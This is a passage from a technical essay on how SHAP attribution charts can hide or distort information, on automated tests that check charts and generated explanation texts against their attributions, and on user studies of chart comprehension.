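No practical chart satisfies the second principle completely. Kindlmann and Scheidegger write in *Algebraic Visualization Design for Pedagogy* that any sufficiently interesting chart has some confusers, and that the designer has to decide which changes in the data must be visible for the chart's purpose.

Mehta, Kindlmann and Kale (2025), in *Designing for Disclosure in Data Visualizations*, studied how charts hide information. They collected 425 examples of visualization techniques from 132 research papers and distinguished two kinds of design decision. Disclosure tactics, such as averaging, grouping or leaving out columns, change the data before it is drawn and so determine what information the chart contains. Emphasis tactics, such as the choice of scale or layout, affect only how the chart presents that information.

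They counted 307 confusers, 73 jumblers, 30 hallucinators and 14 misleaders. The confusers and jumblers often came directly from disclosure tactics, while the hallucinators and misleaders typically came from emphasis tactics. These counts cover techniques in research papers, so they don't measure how common each failure is in everyday charts.

Leaving information out of a chart can be deliberate and useful. In one scenario from Mehta and colleagues, a biostatistician wants to show a drug company that patients fall into clusters without exposing any individual, and chooses a contour plot. A hospital might likewise publish a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values instead of a beeswarm chart, which has a dot for every patient. The bar chart leaves out a lot, but a caption can list what is missing.

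Starting the bar chart's axis at 0.5 makes the bars exaggerate A's lead over B. The chart leaves nothing out, since a reader who checks the tick marks can still recover 1.25 and 0.75. But a caption would have to contradict the bars to correct this, so it is better to redraw the chart.

### Bar charts and the mean absolute value

The bar chart for a single case matches the attributions almost perfectly. The main things it leaves out are the base value and the model's output, so the same bars could belong to a prediction of 3 or of 30.

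Comparing two such charts is riskier. If the software fits each axis to the longest bar, doubling every SHAP value changes only the tick labels. Kindlmann and Scheidegger discuss a graph that a US congressman used to question the funding of Planned Parenthood. Its two lines, one for abortions and one for cancer screening and prevention, form an X, but each has its own vertical scale, so their slopes are not comparable. The SHAP charts of two loan applicants need a common axis for the same reason.

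The version for many cases loses much more information. Suppose the example model has a fourth feature, R, which is independent of the others. R equals 1 in 2 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, and it adds 5 to the log-odds when it equals 1. The SHAP values of A, B and C stay the same. R's SHAP value is 4.9 when R = 1 and −0.1 when R = 0, so its mean absolute value is about 0.2. R therefore ranks third, behind B, although when R = 1 it contributes almost four times as much as A ever does.

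According to SHAP's documentation, the default order gives more weight to broad average effects than to rare large ones. The analyst can instead sort the beeswarm chart's features by their largest absolute SHAP value, which would put R first.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, compare the mean absolute value with three other statistics. The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values. The typical range is the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which ignores outliers. The last statistic is the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values. In the enlarged example, the first three give these results:

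| Feature | Mean absolute value | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| R | 0.2 | 5 | 0 |

R ranks third, then first, then third. The typical range does not capture R's effect at all, because fewer than 5 percent of cases have R = 1. The range captures it, but a single bad record could produce the same result.

Okeson and colleagues found similar disagreements in real models. In a model trained on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had very large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Hours worked per week was in the top three for 34 percent, even though its mean absolute value was lower (0.43, compared with 0.73 for capital gain).

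The same researchers interviewed ten developers experienced with tools like SHAP. All ten used the mean absolute ranking in their work, and some knew that it can miss rare but influential features. Seven later looked at all four rankings for one model, and five talked about using disagreements between the rankings to look for problems. One looked more closely at a feature in the top-three ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an unrealistic value. The extra rankings also left participants less certain of what the model had learned. The researchers intended this because the usual chart had made the model seem simpler than it was.

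An analyst with room for only one summary chart could keep the default order and add each feature's largest absolute SHAP value next to its name. R would then have a label of 4.9 and a bar of 0.2.

### Waterfall and force charts

A waterfall chart omits detail mainly because it is limited to ten rows. In SHAP's census data example, nine features have their own rows and the last row combines the three smallest contributions. The total stays correct, but contributions with opposite signs can cancel within the combined row.

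The analyst can raise the chart's limit to see every row, including the features the chart had combined, but this doesn't bring back any that KernelSHAP may have dropped earlier under its own limit. Both limits default to ten, but only KernelSHAP's changes the SHAP values.

The order of the rows can exaggerate small differences. SHAP sorts the rows of each waterfall chart by the size of the contributions, so a feature at 0.75 and another at 0.74 trade places if the second rises by 0.02. A rise that small may be due to sampling, but the swap is easy to notice. The sorting also puts the same feature in different rows for different people. The function has no setting for a fixed order, so an analyst who wants to compare people row by row has to make the chart another way.

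A waterfall chart's axis can leave out zero because the chart shows changes from the base value. Zero matters more in an ordinary bar chart, where the length of each bar shows the value itself. Kindlmann and Scheidegger make a similar point about world records in the 100-meter dash, where the interesting changes are fractions of a second and no plausible time is close to zero. Log-odds are a partial exception, because zero stands for an even chance. When a prediction crosses zero, the reader should be able to see where.

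The force plot also omits some feature names. By default, SHAP labels a feature only if its absolute SHAP value is more than 5 percent of the sum of all the absolute values. In the example, the sum is 2, so the cutoff is 0.1. If 20 features contributed equally, each would have exactly 5 percent and none would be labeled. The unlabeled segments remain in the bar, so its full width is correct. But if two unlabeled features that push in the same direction swapped SHAP values, the plot would look the same.

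### Beeswarm, violin and scatter charts

The beeswarm chart uses the same red and blue as the waterfall chart, but to show a feature's value rather than the direction of its effect. If high values of a feature lower the output, the beeswarm shows them as red dots on the left, while a waterfall chart for any of the same cases shows the feature in blue. Analysts who use both charts can avoid this clash by setting a different color scale for the beeswarm in SHAP.

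The beeswarm chart also gives every case one dot per row without showing which dots belong to the same case. As a result, models that behave very differently can have the same chart. For example, f = A + 2AB and a new model, h = 3A + 2B − 2AB − 1, both have a base value of 1 and ignore C.

| Case | Output of f | SHAP values of A and B | Output of h | SHAP values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
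| A = 1, B = 1 | 3 | 1.25, 0.75 | 2 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 1 | 0.75, −0.75 | 2 | 1.25, −0.25 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0 | −1.25, 0.25 | 1 | −0.75, 0.75 |
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | −0.75, −0.25 | −1 | −1.25, −0.75 |

In f, changing B affects the output only when A is 1, and in h only when A is 0. Yet the two beeswarm charts are identical, because each feature has the same SHAP values with the same colors in both models, though in different cases. The bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values are identical too.

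Kindlmann and Scheidegger describe a similar confuser in parallel coordinate plots, which have one axis per variable and one line per case. If two lines meet at a point on an axis, the viewer can't tell which is which on the other side.

A scatter chart of A, with the dots colored by B, separates the two models. At A = 1, the red dots are above the blue ones for f and below them for h.

The piles of dots need some care as well. According to SHAP's documentation, the dot version gives "an exact representation of the data" because it does no smoothing. This is true of the horizontal positions, but the vertical ones are a matter of layout. The source code of shapiq, whose developers adapted it from SHAP's, shows how such a layout can work:

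1. The code divides the range of a feature's SHAP values into about 100 narrow bins.
2. It puts the first dot in each bin on the center line of the row and the next ones alternately above and below it. The order within a bin is random.
3. It stretches or squeezes the row so that the tallest pile fills the available height.

A red dot at the top of a pile is therefore there by chance. A pile's thickness does show how many cases it contains, but only relative to other piles in the same row. Suppose the example has 100 cases of each kind. A's row has four piles of 100 dots, and C's has one pile of 400. With this layout, all five piles are equally thick.

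Dots can also cover one another. Kindlmann and Scheidegger show this with a map of taxi trips, where the color that seems to dominate depends on whether the software draws the pick-ups or the drop-offs last, even if the dots are almost transparent. The dots in SHAP's beeswarm chart are fully opaque by default. If the software draws them in the order of the data table, as shapiq's code does, sorting the table differently can change which colors are visible. Making the dots more transparent or the chart taller reduces this effect. The analyst can test for it by shuffling the rows and redrawing the chart.

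Extreme feature values make the other values hard to tell apart by color, because shapiq stretches the color scale from the lowest value to the highest. If 999 people have capital gains of up to 5,000 dollars and one has a gain of 100,000, the 999 share the first 5 percent of the scale, and their dots are almost the same blue. Mehta and colleagues call this a perceptual confuser, because the differences are in the picture but too small for people to see.

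The alternative is to cut the scale off, for example at the 95th percentile. This makes the differences among most people visible but gives everyone above the cutoff the same red. Both methods are defensible if the legend gives the two end values, but the legend in shapiq has only the words "Low" and "High". SHAP's documentation for its beeswarm chart lists a setting for the legend's title but none for the end points of the color scale. Readers can recover SHAP values from the dots, but they can only roughly judge feature values.

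SHAP's standard violin chart loses more of this information, because its color shows the average feature value at each position. In the example, the beeswarm chart's pile for C is half blue and half red. The violin chart would have a single in-between color there, as it would if every case had a mid-range value.

The scatter chart avoids the problem by putting the feature's value on an axis, but it covers only one feature at a time, or two with color. SHAP's version keeps cases with missing feature values on the chart as gray ticks along the vertical axis. It also has an automatic setting for jitter, which moves dots sideways at random so that they overlap less. These random shifts can create patterns that are not in the data, and Mehta and colleagues give jitter as an example of a hallucinator. When a jittered feature takes only whole numbers, readers need to know that the width of each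 column of dots has no meaning.

### Log-odds bars on a probability axis

The force plot has an option for probability labels, which most readers find more familiar than log-odds. The option changes only the labels, so the segment widths still match the SHAP values in log-odds.

Readers will naturally subtract the label at one end of a segment from the label at the other, but the result depends on the order of the segments. If B comes first, its segment runs from 0.731 to 0.852 and A's runs from 0.852 to 0.953. B then seems to add 0.121 and A only 0.101, even though A's segment is wider. If A comes first, A seems to add 0.174 and B only 0.048.

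This happens because a step in log-odds changes the probability less the further it is from an even chance. Going from log-odds of 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 3. Shapley's formula averages over the possible orders of the features, but with the new labels, the effect shown for each feature depends on the order again. That order is not part of the data, so the effects shown are partly an artifact of how the chart arranges the features.

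The starting point is wrong as well, because the label there is 0.73 and not the average probability of 0.67.

One remedy is to compute SHAP values for the probability itself. Another is to keep the SHAP values for log-odds and multiply them all by the same factor, chosen so that they add up to the difference between the predicted probability and the average one. That difference is 0.282 and the log-odds values add up to 2, so the factor is 0.141. Here are all the versions for A = B = C = 1:

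| Method | Start | A | B | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Probability labels, B first | 0.73 | 0.101 | 0.121 | 0.95 |
| Probability labels, A first | 0.73 | 0.174 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| Rescaled log-odds values | 0.67 | 0.176 | 0.106 | 0.95 |
| SHAP values for the probability | 0.67 | 0.199 | 0.083 | 0.95 |

Rescaling is quick and does not depend on the order of the features. The rescaled values start and end at the right probabilities, but they are not the SHAP values of the probability. They keep the ratio from the log-odds, where A counts 1.7 times as much as B, although A counts 2.4 times as much for the probability.

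Rescaling can also be impossible. For A = 1 and B = C = 0, the log-odds SHAP values are 0.75 for A and −0.75 for B, which add up to 0. The predicted probability is 0.73, which is 0.06 above the average, and no factor can turn 0 into 0.06. The SHAP values for the probability are 0.143 for A and −0.083 for B, which do add up to 0.06.

The result is even worse if an output is below the base value in log-odds but above the average in probability, because the factor is then negative and every bar changes direction. With the example's background data, this would happen to any case with log-odds between 0.71 and 1. At log-odds of 0.9, the SHAP values would add up to −0.1 and the probability would be 0.04 above average, so the factor would be −0.4.

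If readers need to know how much each feature contributed to a probability, the analyst should therefore recalculate the SHAP values for the probability itself. The drawback is that in models that are additive in log-odds, such as logistic regression, features interact on the probability scale, so each feature's SHAP values no longer follow an exact curve.

For such models, it is better to keep the log-odds axis and print the probability only at the output. In the example, the output label would read "log-odds 3, probability 95 percent", and the segments would have no probabilities for readers to subtract.

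## Automated tests that a chart matches its attributions

Automated tests can find many mismatches between a chart and its SHAP values. They are worth running even with a widely used plotting library, because a bug in the library can change the picture without causing an error message. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2025) examined 564 bugs from five libraries in *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries*. The most common symptom, seen in about 40 percent of the bugs, was a wrong or inaccurate plot. In one case ggplot2, a library for the programming language R, used the wrong colors in a chart of 53,940 diamonds by price and weight, which made diamonds costing between 5,000 and 7,500 dollars look far more common than they were.

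### Recovering the numbers from the picture

A recovery test reverses the drawing. It measures each bar in the finished chart, converts the measurement to a number and compares that number with the table of SHAP values. If the axis has the values x₀ and x₁ at pixels p₀ and p₁, a bar that ends at pixel p has the value

$$x=x_0+(p-p_0)\,\frac{x_1-x_0}{p_1-p_0}$$

Suppose the bar chart for A = B = C = 1 has 0 at pixel 100 and 1 at pixel 600, so each pixel represents 0.002. A's attribution is 1.25, so its bar should end at pixel 725 (100 + 1.25 × 500). B's is 0.75, so its bar should end at pixel 475.

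If the software rounds positions to whole pixels, the end of a bar and the two tick marks can each be off by up to half a pixel. For A's bar, these errors total at most 0.0025, a little more than one pixel. A tolerance of two pixels, or 0.004, lets correct charts pass and still catches any error large enough to see.

The test makes four comparisons:

- Value: each recovered SHAP value is within the tolerance of the one in the table.
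- Sign: each bar is on the correct side of zero and has the color for that side. Bars shorter than the tolerance are exempt.
- Rank: the bars have the same order of length as the values in the table. Features count as tied if they differ by less than twice the tolerance, because both bars can be off.
- Name: the text next to each bar names the feature that has this value in the table.

To compare errors across charts, the analyst needs a measure that does not depend on the scale. Dividing each error by the true value is impossible for C, whose value is 0, and exaggerates errors in short bars. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, divide by the largest absolute value in the chart instead. With φ̂ᵢ as the recovered value of feature i, their measure is

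$$E=\frac{100\%}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{|\hat\phi_i-\phi_i|}{\max_j|\phi_j|}$$

This average is useful for comparing methods. A pass-or-fail test should use the largest error, because one missing bar among twenty adds at most 5 percentage points to the average.

The test should also recover each value from the bar's length. This catches an axis that starts at 0.5, because the lengths are then 0.75 and 0.25. In a waterfall chart, only the length gives the SHAP value, so the test should also check that the first step starts at the base value of 1 and the last ends at the output of 3.

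A test can often check a chart without measuring pixels, because plotting libraries keep a record of the shapes they draw. In matplotlib, the Python library behind most of SHAP's charts, a bar is a rectangle with a stored position, width and height, which a test can read directly. Such a test misses faults that arise when the software turns the shapes into an image, such as one shape covering another. Checking the stored shapes is quick enough to do for every chart, and the analyst can check the images for a sample.

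A recovery test also needs a tolerance for color. *VisuaLint* (Hopkins, Correll and Satyanarayan, 2020) describes a tool that checks a chart's specification and shapes for faults such as truncated axes and missing legends. The tool also flags colors that differ by less than about 2 on a scale of perceived color difference, because some people cannot tell them apart. A recovery test can use this threshold by requiring each bar's color to be within 2 of the intended one. In a beeswarm chart, the threshold also limits how precisely anyone could recover feature values from the colors.

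### Charts that exist only as images

An auditor may have only an image of a chart, with no record of its shapes. Interactive tools can recover the numbers if the user marks the axis and clicks on each bar. The five practitioners whom He and colleagues interviewed all trusted such tools but found them tedious. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can produce a table of the numbers in seconds but makes larger errors.

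In a pilot, He and colleagues drew 50 charts with and without printed values and had Gemini 2.5 Flash fill in the tables. The average error was 1.3 percent with printed values and 7.2 percent without. They then tested 11 models on 3,600 charts without printed values. On bar charts, the two best models had an average error of about 3.8 percent of the largest value, and GPT-4.1 had an average error of 10.5 percent. For A's bar, 3.8 percent is about 0.05, roughly twelve times the two-pixel tolerance.

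SHAP's bar and waterfall charts print each value next to its bar. This makes the charts easier for a model to read but weakens the test, because the model can copy the printed 1.25 without measuring the bar, and its answer will match the table even if the bar is too short. The analyst should therefore remove the printed values from the image before the model reads it and check those values separately.

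Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, used harder charts, with several series each and no printed values. On a 0-to-100 scale that gives no credit for values more than 10 percent off, GPT-5.1 scored 51, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88. When they ran a smaller model, TinyChart, 20 times on each chart, the 20 tables were not all the same for 99.4 percent of the charts. Taking the median of each table cell across repeated runs improved all five models they tried, and tables that varied more between runs tended to be less accurate.

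In *ChartAB*, Bansal, Soselia and colleagues (2025) likewise found that the models they tested did not perceive chart details accurately. Models also missed many drawing errors. In the study by Lu and colleagues, they detected 29 to 57 percent of incorrect plots, depending on the prompt, and adding information to the prompt did not always help. Developers have since released stronger models, so current error rates may be lower. Reading the stored shapes, when available, is still the better test because it is exact.

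### Metamorphic tests

A recovery test needs marks that software can measure one by one, which rules out violin charts and crowded beeswarm charts. A metamorphic test instead changes the input in a known way and checks that the picture changes as it should. Programmers developed this kind of test for software whose correct output is hard to know in advance. McNutt and colleagues describe a team that tested compilers for graphics processors by adding code that would never run. The image should have stayed the same, and the cases in which it changed led the team to more than 60 bugs.

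McNutt and colleagues brought the method to charts. Their test passes if this expression is true:

$$\mathrm{Eq}\bigl(v(\alpha(x)),\;\omega(v(x))\bigr)$$

As in Kindlmann and Scheidegger's equation, α changes the input, v draws the chart and ω makes the expected change to the picture. Here x is the data together with the chart's specification, and Eq is a rule for when two pictures count as equal.

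They built four tests of this kind:

- Shuffle puts the data rows in a different order. The picture should stay the same, apart from a set number of pixels.
- Bootstrap redraws a bar chart many times from random samples of the rows behind each bar, drawn with replacement. The order of the bars should stay the same in most of the redrawn charts.
- Contract Records cuts every bar down to as many rows as the bar with the fewest. The order should again hold.
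- Randomize assigns the values to the bars at random. This time the picture should change, because a difference between bars that survives random assignment did not depend on the categories.

In a scatterplot of countries, the Shuffle test showed that the colors visible in a crowded area depended on which dots the software drew last. The Bootstrap test distinguished between bar charts that looked identical but came from different data, such as one in which a single outlier caused the difference between the bars.

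The main experiment used 600 artificial charts, each with two bars showing the averages of two random samples. McNutt and colleagues varied the gap between the true averages, the sample size, the number of outliers or the spread of the data. They ran each test except Shuffle 100 times per chart and measured how much the difference between the bars varied. The difference generally varied more when the data had worse problems. This shows that the tests respond to the faults they are meant to find, but McNutt and colleagues did not set a pass mark, so the experiment gives no rate of false alarms.

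False alarms are still likely. A chart with overlapping dots can fail the Shuffle test even when the overlap hides nothing important. McNutt and colleagues prefer an unnecessary warning to a missed fault, as designers of code-checking tools usually do. They also caution that people may start to ignore the warnings, or take their absence as an endorsement. The published code from Tableau Research is a proof of concept that handles only some types of chart and can take more than a minute to check a single chart.

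### Seven tests for SHAP charts

The same equation gives the seven tests for SHAP charts in this table. The last two adapt Shuffle and Bootstrap, and the other five apply the equation to SHAP and are not published tests.

| Change | Expected picture | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the columns, together with their names | The same picture | Names next to the wrong bars |
| Negate the model | Bars mirrored at zero, with the two colors swapped | Lost or reversed signs |
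| Double all SHAP values | Bars twice as long on a fixed axis, or the same bars with doubled tick labels | Bars cut off at the edge, outdated tick labels |
| Swap the SHAP values of two features | The same bars, with the two names exchanged | Names in a fixed order, features without a label of their own |
| Add an unused feature | The same bars and one empty row | Features that lose their row |
| Shuffle the rows behind a beeswarm chart | The same dots, with the same horizontal positions and colors | Hidden dots, SHAP values paired with the wrong cases |
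| Resample the background data | The same order of bars in nearly every redrawn chart | A ranking that depends on the sample |

Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to run most of these tests. Moving all the text by one pixel changes thousands of pixels but not the chart's meaning, while swapping the names A and B by mistake changes only a few pixels and makes the chart wrong. In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues also call pixel difference an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Recovering the numbers from both images and comparing the two tables is better.

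Correll and colleagues used pixel differences to search for designs that hide a flaw in the data. They added 10 identical values to a sample of 50 and looked for the settings that made the charts with and without those values most alike. With fully opaque dots, the extra values almost disappeared. An analyst can run the same search on a beeswarm chart to find which dot sizes and opacities would hide an important group of cases.

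The expected picture also depends on the type of chart. When an analyst negates the model, the beeswarm's dots should move to the other side of zero but keep their colors, because the colors show feature values. A bar chart of mean absolute values should not change. This is the confuser from the previous section, and the test confirms that the software draws the chart as designed.

Adding an unused feature can reveal an effect of the row limit. A waterfall chart limited to ten rows gives each of ten features its own row. With an eleventh feature whose SHAP value is 0, the chart names only nine features and merges the other two into one row. The tenth feature loses its name, although its SHAP value and the prediction are unchanged.

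Shuffling the rows of a beeswarm chart can cause a false alarm, because the layout may place dots at random heights within a pile. Fixing the random numbers does not help, because shuffling assigns them to different cases. The analyst can first redraw the original chart several times to measure how much it varies, then fail the shuffled version only if it differs by more than that. This could happen if the table lists cases from low to high age, since the red dots may cover the blue ones and shuffling will then reduce the share of red in the image.

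A test that resamples the background data needs a pass mark, such as the same feature order in 95 of 100 redrawn charts. With 25 background rows, the running example would usually fail, because B ranks ahead of A about 7 percent of the time. Such a failure comes from how the attributions are computed, so a different chart design would not fix it.

### Six contributions that cancel

A waterfall chart of 15 features names nine and merges the other six into one row. Suppose three of those six have SHAP values of +0.3 and the other three have −0.3. The values add up to 0, so the merged row has no bar. The row would look the same if the model did not use any of the six.

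Most tests do not detect this problem. The recovery test reads a total of 0 from the merged row, which matches the table, and the row correctly stays at 0 when the analyst doubles the SHAP values or negates the model. But the chart fails if the analyst swaps the values of two merged features, one at +0.3 and the other at −0.3, because the picture does not change. It would also fail a recovery test that requires all 15 names to appear.

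Software can also check for cancellation directly. With M as the set of merged features, the hidden amount is

$$h=\sum_{i\in M}|\phi_i|-\Bigl|\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i\Bigr|$$

For the six features here, h is 1.8 − 0 = 1.8, and for six unused features it is 0. A reasonable rule is to warn whenever h is larger than the shortest named bar. The chart can then split the merged row into two, one for the positive contributions (+0.9) and one for the negative ones (−0.9), so that the six features no longer appear to do nothing.

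### Models with a planted relationship

The tests above that start from the table of SHAP values assume the table is correct. To test every step from model to chart, an analyst can build a model whose correct chart is known in advance and run it through the same software as the real model.

Researchers already test attribution methods this way. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) introduced artificial datasets with known distributions. But as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a network trained on data with a known relationship may not use the intended features. An attribution that doesn't match those features could still be correct. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with neural networks that its developers wrote by hand instead of training.

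For a SHAP chart, a linear model with twelve features is a good start:

$$f=x_1-2x_2+3x_3-4x_4+\dots+11x_{11}-12x_{12}$$

The features are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When all of them are 1, each feature's SHAP value is half its coefficient. The waterfall chart should have its longest bar, −6, for feature 12 and its shortest named bar, −2, for feature 4. The merged row should contain 0.5 − 1 + 1.5 = 1. No two features have SHAP values of the same size, so accidentally swapping any two columns changes the table. The change is visible in the chart unless both features are in the merged row. Raising the chart's row limit to 12 makes those swaps visible too.

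This test can catch errors that the additivity check and the recovery test both miss. Suppose f is the log-odds of "yes", but the software explains "no" by mistake. The log-odds of "no" are −f, so every SHAP value has the wrong sign. The values still add up correctly for "no", and the chart matches its table. But feature 12's bar points to the right instead of the left, so the planted test fails.

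A linear model reveals little about sampling error, so the analyst also needs a planted model with an interaction, such as 8ABC. The tests should also cover several chart settings, because Lu and colleagues found that specifying visual properties was the most frequent trigger of bugs. Developers of plotting libraries often save a reference image and compare it with the output of each new version. This catches unintended changes but misses errors already in the saved image.

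*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes five metamorphic tests for real models, which compare attributions with the model's behavior and do not involve a chart. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb tried the tests on accurate models of house prices and wine quality. One test checks that shifting the feature with the largest attribution changes the prediction more than shifting the feature with the smallest attribution by the same amount. SHAP failed it in 6 percent of the housing cases and 26 percent of the wine cases. Another test checks that the effects of shifting the top two features are roughly proportional to their attributions. SHAP failed it in 51 percent of the housing cases and 70 percent of the wine cases.

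Spieker and colleagues note that a failure does not always mean the attribution method is at fault. Correct SHAP values can fail both tests even for a linear model, because they do not measure the model's slopes. In the model 3x + y, if x is 0.1 above its average and y is 1 above its average, their SHAP values are 0.3 and 1. But raising x by 1 adds 3 to the output, while raising y by 1 adds 1.

A chart can pass all the drawing tests and still show a wrong attribution, such as the 0.5 that KernelSHAP gave C when it sampled only two coalitions. Planted models can reveal such errors in the software, but accurate values on a small model do not guarantee accurate values on a large one. None of these tests can detect a reader's misinterpretation, because the image and the table are both correct in that case.

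### Text written from SHAP values

Some systems use a language model to turn SHAP values into a short explanation in words. Such a text is another encoding of the attributions, so software can test it like a chart, by recovering the facts and comparing them with the table. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, have a second language model extract three facts about each feature from the text: its rank, the sign of its contribution and its value. Here "value" means the feature's own value, such as an age of 30, and not its SHAP value. For each kind of fact, the score is

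$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}[\hat q_i=q_i]$$

T is the set of features for which the text gives that fact. The bracket is 1 if the extracted fact q̂ᵢ matches the true one and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a text states that, for A = B = C = 1, B = 1 raised the prediction most and A = 1 raised it a little less. The agreement is 2 out of 2 for value and for sign, but 0 out of 2 for rank, because a single swap counts as two rank errors.

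*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a fact as correct if the text leaves it out. A text without any feature values then gets a perfect score for value, so the paper's scores are not directly comparable with those from the formula above.

The extracting model can also make mistakes. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested theirs on 60 texts with deliberate errors and 53 correct texts. It flagged all 60 texts with errors and one correct text. The samples are small, but they suggest the method misses few errors of this kind.

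The most recent error rates come from Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. Five language models explained 400 unfavorable decisions about loans, promotions, schooling and law school admission, using the three features with the largest SHAP values. A manual check of 100 texts found that the extraction was completely correct for 94. The scores are percentages:

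| Language model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Sign errors are the most serious because they mislead people about whether something counted for or against them. In 86 percent of the sign errors, the text presented a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience was favorable for every employee who had it, but 37 of 39 texts by GPT-4o mini presented it as unfavorable, on the grounds that more experience goes with stability.

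An average score can hide who gets the wrong explanations. GPT-4o mini gave the correct sign for the most important feature to 37 percent of the women and 70 percent of the men, because more of the women than of the men had one to five years of experience.

Negating the SHAP values is a good metamorphic test for text as well. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs and the order of importance in the table before giving it to four language models. The texts should have followed the reversed signs, but 15 to 31 percent of their signs matched the original table, when ordinary errors would explain at most about 4 percent. The language models seem to have replaced implausible claims with plausible ones, such as that failing classes in the past lowers a student's chance of passing. In practice, this can hide faults in the explained model, because an explanation is most useful when that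 model has learned something wrong or surprising.

Automatic checks can also improve the text before anyone reads it. In a test by He and Martens, the check found at least one error in 30 of 100 texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote the texts using a list of the features with errors and the type of each error. After one revision, 6 texts still had errors, and after two, 3 did. More detailed instructions for fixing the errors did not help, and left 9 texts with errors after two revisions. When the system also asked for smoother writing, rank agreement fell on four of the five datasets.

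Some of the remaining errors arose because the check extracted facts incorrectly from correct texts. He and Martens therefore had five language models extract the facts and took a majority vote, which improved the results for four of the five models they tested for writing the texts.

A text can match the SHAP values on value, sign and rank and still add claims that have no basis in them. In the schooling data, the predictive model did not use the students' health, and the prompt made this clear. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in about 28 percent of its texts for students in poor health, and in nearly half of those mentions, health was presented as affecting the outcome. The test should therefore list every feature that the text presents as a cause and reject the text if the list includes one that the predictive model does not use.

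## What people take from SHAP charts

Someone who looks at the bar chart for A = B = C = 1 can go wrong in three ways. She can misread the marks, for example by thinking B's bar stands for a lower output. She can read the bar correctly as 0.75 but mistake that number for a different quantity, such as how far the output would fall if B changed to 0. Or, if the features have familiar names like income and age, she can answer from her own beliefs about them and barely use the chart. These errors need different remedies, but researchers can't distinguish them in an experiment if they only count wrong answers.

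### Bar, waterfall and force charts compared

Collaris and colleagues tested 546 people, recruited online, on three of the SHAP library's charts for single predictions. The model predicted Boston house prices from 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. In the first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree each saw two of the three charts, each for a different house. They answered nine multiple-choice questions per chart: two about which features mattered most, four about whether features raised or lowered the price, and three about the combined effect of several features.

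The regression that Collaris and colleagues fitted to the answers implies these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

| Questions about | Bar | Waterfall | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Combined effect | 49% | 56% | 40% |

Participants did about equally well with the bar and waterfall charts. This was unexpected, because only the waterfall chart shows how the contributions add up. Collaris and colleagues suggest that the waterfall chart also takes more mental effort, and that this cancels the benefit. The response times offer little support for this, since participants were clearly slower only with the force plot, on the questions about importance. The experiment could also have missed a small advantage for the waterfall chart, because the researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized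 differences.

Over all nine questions, the share of correct answers was only about 6 percentage points lower with the force plot than with the bar chart. The gap disappeared among people who saw the force plot after a bar or waterfall chart, probably because they had learned from the easier chart what the segments meant.

Collaris and colleagues point out that layout may explain part of the gap. Their bar and waterfall charts list the features from top to bottom, while the force plot puts them side by side, which may be less familiar or harder to read. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the idea of pushing forces confuses people. This distinction matters less to an analyst choosing among the library's charts, because the force plot comes with the side-by-side layout.

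The second experiment tested whether better design would help. Collaris and colleagues suspected that some of SHAP's defaults were confusing. The waterfall chart runs from bottom to top, and the force plot puts features that raise the price on the left, while the other charts put them on the right. They reversed both charts and repeated the test with 279 new people.

Neither redesign clearly helped. Participants did slightly worse overall than in the first experiment, mainly on the questions about importance. The force plot no longer seemed much worse than the other charts, but the evidence that it had improved was weak, and the two experiments had different participants. Collaris and colleagues still advise against force plots and tentatively recommend bar charts as the simplest option.

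The researchers had also expected more experienced people to benefit from the more complex charts, but found no sign of this. Self-rated skill with charts made no difference. People who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but gave slightly fewer correct answers.

A much smaller test also favored the bar chart over the waterfall chart. Cunha (2025), in *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 11 people, all with a mathematical or statistical background, to diagnose an invented disease using SHAP charts. They gave the correct diagnosis in 40.6 percent of cases with a bar chart, 37.5 percent with a beeswarm chart and 25 percent with a waterfall chart. Only three or four people used each chart, and the gap between bar and waterfall was 13 correct answers against 8, out of 32 each. The test deliberately included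 cases the model got wrong, so someone who understood the model perfectly could still give a wrong diagnosis.

### Six displays of one biased model

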